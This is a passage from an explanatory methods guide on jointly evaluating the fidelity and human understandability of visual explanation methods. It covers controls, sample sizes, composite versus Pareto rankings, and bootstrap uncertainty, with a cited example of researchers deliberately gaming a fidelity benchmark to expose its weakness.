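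Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took this much further without improving any explanation. They gave a text classifier a detector, which identifies whether the input is a whole text, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. For whole texts, the system returns the original prediction and explanation. It assigns the original label full confidence when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when given only the remaining words.

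On film reviews, this raised one attention-based method's score, measured as the fall in confidence after removing the highlighted words, from 0.18 to 0.89. With random highlights, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than that of any unmodified method in the comparison. The classifier's performance on whole texts did not change. A similar detector should be possible for images, because a photograph with black patches is easy to recognise.

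Adding a plausibility score does not protect the combined number from changes that raise fidelity but leave the highlights people see the same. If plausibility stays at 0.5, raising fidelity from 0.18 to 0.89 lifts the harmonic mean from 0.26 to 0.64.

Schuff and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the HotpotQA leaderboard, a public competition that ranks question-answering systems by a score that multiplies the quality of the answer by the quality of the supporting facts for each question. The researchers asked 75 people to rate ten of these systems and five artificial ones. The leaderboard score correlated moderately with the ratings for earlier systems, and weakly or negatively for later ones. This fits the idea that developers learned to raise the score without helping users, but ten systems with five raters each are too few to rule out chance.

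Makers of feature visualisations already optimise a composite when they use a regulariser, because they maximise the activation minus a weighted penalty. In the two-pixel example, a weight of 5 on the smoothness penalty gives an image with an activation of 0.4, and a weight of 2 gives one with an activation of 1.0. If an evaluator scores both images by activation minus the same penalty, the winner depends on the evaluator's weight. The smoother image wins with a weight of 5, scoring 0.20 against −0.25, but loses with a weight of 2, scoring 0.32 against 0.50.

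## Running and reporting a joint evaluation

Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring fidelity and understanding together. Stefanowski says research on explanations still lacks a unified evaluation framework, and *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. The following procedure combines steps from separate studies, and nobody has validated it as a whole. It is meant for a small team comparing feature-visualisation methods on one model.

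### Decisions to make before seeing any pictures

The team first writes down the claim it will test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that each fidelity measure tests the model's behaviour against a claim that somebody has attributed to the explanation. The claims "this image shows what activates the channel most" and "this image shows how the channel responds to ordinary photographs" need different tests. A usable claim also names the units and the people, as in "For random channels in this layer, people with no training predict responses to new photographs better after seeing method B's images than after seeing method A's."

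Next, the team draws units at random and records the exclusion rules before it generates any visualisations. Otherwise it may end up choosing units that make a favoured method look good. The sample should include as many units as the budget allows, because in the pilot by Colin and colleagues the average score from 30 units had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.028 for all 80 units with three trials each on a single image.

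Exclusion rules can remove the most interesting units. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) discarded SAE features with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background, then drew 1,000 of the remaining features at random. That rule would exclude a feature for the snow behind huskies.

SAE features also vary between training runs. When Colin and colleagues retrained their SAEs from a different random start, 84 per cent of the DINOv2 features had a close match in the new SAE, but only 50 per cent of the CLIP features did. A team running a joint evaluation should therefore publish the SAE it used, or repeat the evaluation with a second one.

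Finally, the team tunes each method on a separate set of units and then fixes its settings.

### Two measurements of fidelity

A method should be able to fail either of the two fidelity measurements while passing the other, and no method in the comparison should directly optimise either one. One could measure activation, and the other could measure whether the image activates the same channels as natural images do.

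For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues measured activation with AUC, the probability that a visualisation activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph does. Suppose a method makes three images for a unit and the team compares each with 100 photographs. If the visualisation has the higher activation in 270 of the 300 pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Once an image's activation exceeds every photograph's, raising it further doesn't change the AUC. Almost any optimised image would score close to 1 against random photographs. Choosing the controls from the top 1 per cent of the unit's ranking makes the test harder.

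For the other measurement, the team can compare activations layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did. If one of the methods optimises that similarity, as VITAL does, the team can instead remove the main object from the finished image and see whether the activation falls.

Instead of averaging the two results, the team should name one as the main measure in advance and use the other as a check.

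### The prediction task and its size

For the prediction task, people do the usual forced-choice test and rate their confidence in each answer. Each person sees a given unit only once, so they can't use what they learned about it from one method to help them with another.

The two new photographs in each question should look alike, because this makes it harder to answer by elimination. Gu and colleagues paired images that the model represented similarly but that activated the feature to very different degrees.

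Every method should supply the same number of images, because extra images can raise or lower accuracy. Gu and colleagues also changed a feature's activation inside the model and turned the altered representation back into an image. They added these reconstructions to natural exemplars and gave them to an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, for the task. For DINOv3 features, its accuracy rose from 66.3 to 68.2 per cent on one set of bird photographs but fell from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent on ImageNet. People might respond differently to the added images than GPT-5.6-Terra did.

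A comparison of four methods with three controls has seven conditions. Suppose that 70 people each answer 35 questions, five per condition, about a sample of 70 units. That gives 2,450 answers, or 350 per condition, with five for each unit in each condition. If accuracy is around 75 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 3.3 percentage points. The study would detect a true difference of 9 points about four times in five, and would often miss smaller ones. Variation between people and units could make it less sensitive.

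Such a study is affordable. Colin and colleagues paid participants 2.95 dollars each to give about 35 answers in 10 to 13 minutes. They kept only people who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks, and whose completion time was not extreme. About 86 per cent qualified. At the same pay and pass rate, the joint evaluation would require about 82 recruits and cost roughly 240 dollars before fees. More demanding tasks cost more because they take longer. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, people needed 25 minutes on average to explain just two features and predict their activations patch by patch.

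Asking a few people many questions is a poor substitute for asking more people. To check an automatic score against human judgement, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) collected 2,063 answers, about 258 each from only eight colleagues and relatives, who may not be typical.

### Three controls

| Control | What participants see | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
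| Uninformative images | Photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking | How well people do by elimination and guesswork |
| Natural exemplars | Photographs that activate the unit strongly | Whether generated images teach people more than photographs do |
| Wrong unit | Images that the same method made for another random unit | How much of the score has nothing to do with the unit |

If the trials include weakly activating images, the team should use the same photographs in every condition. Elimination then works equally well for all the methods, and one uninformative control can serve as their shared baseline. The team should divide the wrong-unit trials equally among the methods, because each has its own visual style.

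The wrong-unit control can also test the fidelity measures. The team feeds an image made for unit 42 into the network and scores it as an explanation of unit 17. If it scores almost as well as unit 17's own image, the measure probably gives high scores for something general, such as high contrast. But two random units may happen to respond to similar things, so the average over many pairs matters more than any one pair.

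The same plan works for saliency maps with some substitutions. Researchers could measure fidelity using deletion with a suitable fill and a planted cause. Participants would predict the classifier's decision, and a map made for another photograph would replace the image of the wrong unit.

### Alternatives to a composite score

Suppose that the invented methods A, B and C from the comparison of combination rules keep their scores, but the second score now measures predictive understanding. A new method, D, joins them:

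| | Fidelity | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 |

**Fidelity threshold.** The team discards every method below a set level of fidelity and ranks the rest by understanding. With a threshold of 0.50, C drops out and the order is B, D, A. With a threshold of 0.25, C comes first, and with 0.70 only A remains. The choice of threshold therefore affects the ranking as much as the choice of weight does in a composite score. The team should set the threshold before seeing the results and report what happens at other levels. It should be no lower than the wrong-unit score, since a method must beat that score to be useful.

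The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Here, B dominates D, and the front consists of A, B and C. The front does not rank these three methods. Unlike a composite score, it needs no weights, and it stays the same if the team stretches either scale.

Stefanowski describes choosing the option on a front that is closest to an ideal point, which here would be (1, 1). He and his colleagues used this method for counterfactual explanations (descriptions of what would have to change to alter a decision). But the result depends on how the team measures distance. B is closest in a straight line, at 0.60, against 0.70 for C and 0.80 for A. If the team adds the two shortfalls instead, C is closest, at 0.75, against 0.85 for both A and B. The ideal-point method is therefore another composite,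 in which the distance formula sets the trade-off between the two scores, as weights would.

In a matched-fidelity comparison, the team adjusts every method to the same fidelity and compares only understanding. Suppose a stronger regulariser lowers A's fidelity to 0.60 and raises its understanding to 0.45, while a weaker one brings C to a fidelity of 0.60 and an understanding of 0.70. C then scores higher than B, and B higher than A, so matching ranks three methods that the Pareto front could not.

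Methods have to match on each unit, not just on average. Zhou and colleagues brought their three methods to similar average activations over 100 features, but on one feature reported separately, MACO reached 14.65 and DiffExplainer 16.53. Some methods also have no setting that changes fidelity smoothly, and methods matched on activation may still differ on the layer-by-layer check.

### How often each method comes first

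A ranking always has a winner, even when the methods are equally good. In *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) simulated two competitions between five algorithms on 50 test cases. Both produced the same ranking, although the algorithms differed clearly in one competition and all the scores came from the same distribution in the other. None of 83 real biomedical image analysis competitions with results in journals had displayed the uncertainty of its ranking.

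Wiesenfarth and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, drawing new samples from the data with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and ranking the methods again each time. In a joint evaluation, the team should resample both units and participants, because it wants conclusions that hold for other units and other people. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) does this by drawing the rows and columns of a data table separately. If a draw includes a participant twice and a unit three times, that participant's answer about that unit counts six times. The team should compute the fidelity scores on the same draw of units, so that a lucky draw affects both measurements.

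Resampling only the participants makes the results look too certain. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) splits the variance of a result into a part from the participants, a part from the test conditions (here, the units) and noise. Suppose these are 4, 9 and 3, in squared percentage points:

| What the team resamples | Estimated variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
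| Participants only | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2.6 |
| Participants and units | 4 + 9 + 3 × 3 = 22 | 4.7 |
| True value | 4 + 9 + 3 = 16 | 4.0 |

Resampling both of them counts the noise three times, so it overestimates the variance. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* suggests correcting this by resampling the individual answers as though they were unrelated and subtracting twice the resulting variance. Here that variance would be about 3, so the corrected estimate would be about 22 − 6 = 16. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a 2000 proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for such data.

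The team can then report, for example, that B came first on the composite in 640 of 1,000 resamples, D in 290 and C in 70. These shares are not the probabilities that each method is truly the best. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) warns that the standard bootstrap tends to understate how much ranks vary, and that rankings may become less certain as the number of methods grows.

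Dominance is uncertain too. If an understanding score of 0 means 50 per cent accuracy and 1 means 100 per cent, B's score of 0.55 corresponds to 77.5 per cent and D's 0.50 to 75 per cent. If the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, D would beat B on understanding in about 22 per cent of repeated studies, even if B's true advantage were 2.5 points. The team should also report how often each method is on the front.

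Anyone who publishes a composite score should report both component scores and their intervals beside it, because one component can improve while the other gets worse. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), for example, used explanations to train classifiers not to rely on shortcuts such as background cues. One training objective could make a classifier more resistant to shortcuts and more focused on the foreground, but lower the fidelity of its explanations.

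Wiesenfarth and colleagues recommend a line plot, which can show each method's rank under several combination rules. If the lines cross, the methods' order depends on the rule.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People beat chance with uninformative images | They can answer by elimination | Use more similar photographs, and measure gains from the control's score |
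| Images of the wrong unit help as much as the right ones | The images say little about the unit | Make no claim that the method explains units |
| People are near chance with natural exemplars | The questions are too hard, or the units have no clear meaning | Try easier pairs before comparing methods |
| The ranking changes with the encoder or the removal method | The score depends on the measuring tool | Publish every version, and treat the order as unresolved |
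| Confidence is high but accuracy is low | The images mislead people | Report confident errors separately |

The team measures confident errors by taking the answers with the highest confidence rating and calculating the share that were wrong. Suppose people answer correctly 70 per cent of the time with each of two methods, but 10 per cent of their most confident answers are wrong with the first method and 30 per cent with the second. The first method is safer because people can better tell when they don't know. *Keeping Parts Honest* ran a pilot in which 33 people predicted classifiers' decisions from four kinds of explanation. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly with the paper's own method.

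### Matching the report to its purpose

| Purpose | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Debugging a model | A high fidelity threshold, then ranking by understanding |
| Comparing methods | Matched fidelity if every method can be tuned, otherwise a Pareto front |
| Informing end users | A fidelity threshold, then ranking by how well the intended users predict the model, with a limit on confident errors |

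Plausibility should play no part in debugging, as the snow map shows. Developers can tolerate some confusing pictures, since they can test any idea a picture gives them by changing the image and rerunning the model.

Researchers comparing methods don't know what every reader will need, so they should not pick a winner for them. Reporting the front leaves that choice to readers, while comparing methods at matched fidelity shows only which one people learn most from at that level.

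End users usually can't run the model again to check what a picture suggests, so they may base a decision on a confident mistake. The prediction task should therefore test people from the intended audience on the kinds of image they will see in practice. If no method meets both the fidelity threshold and the limit on confident errors, the team should not show users any of the pictures.
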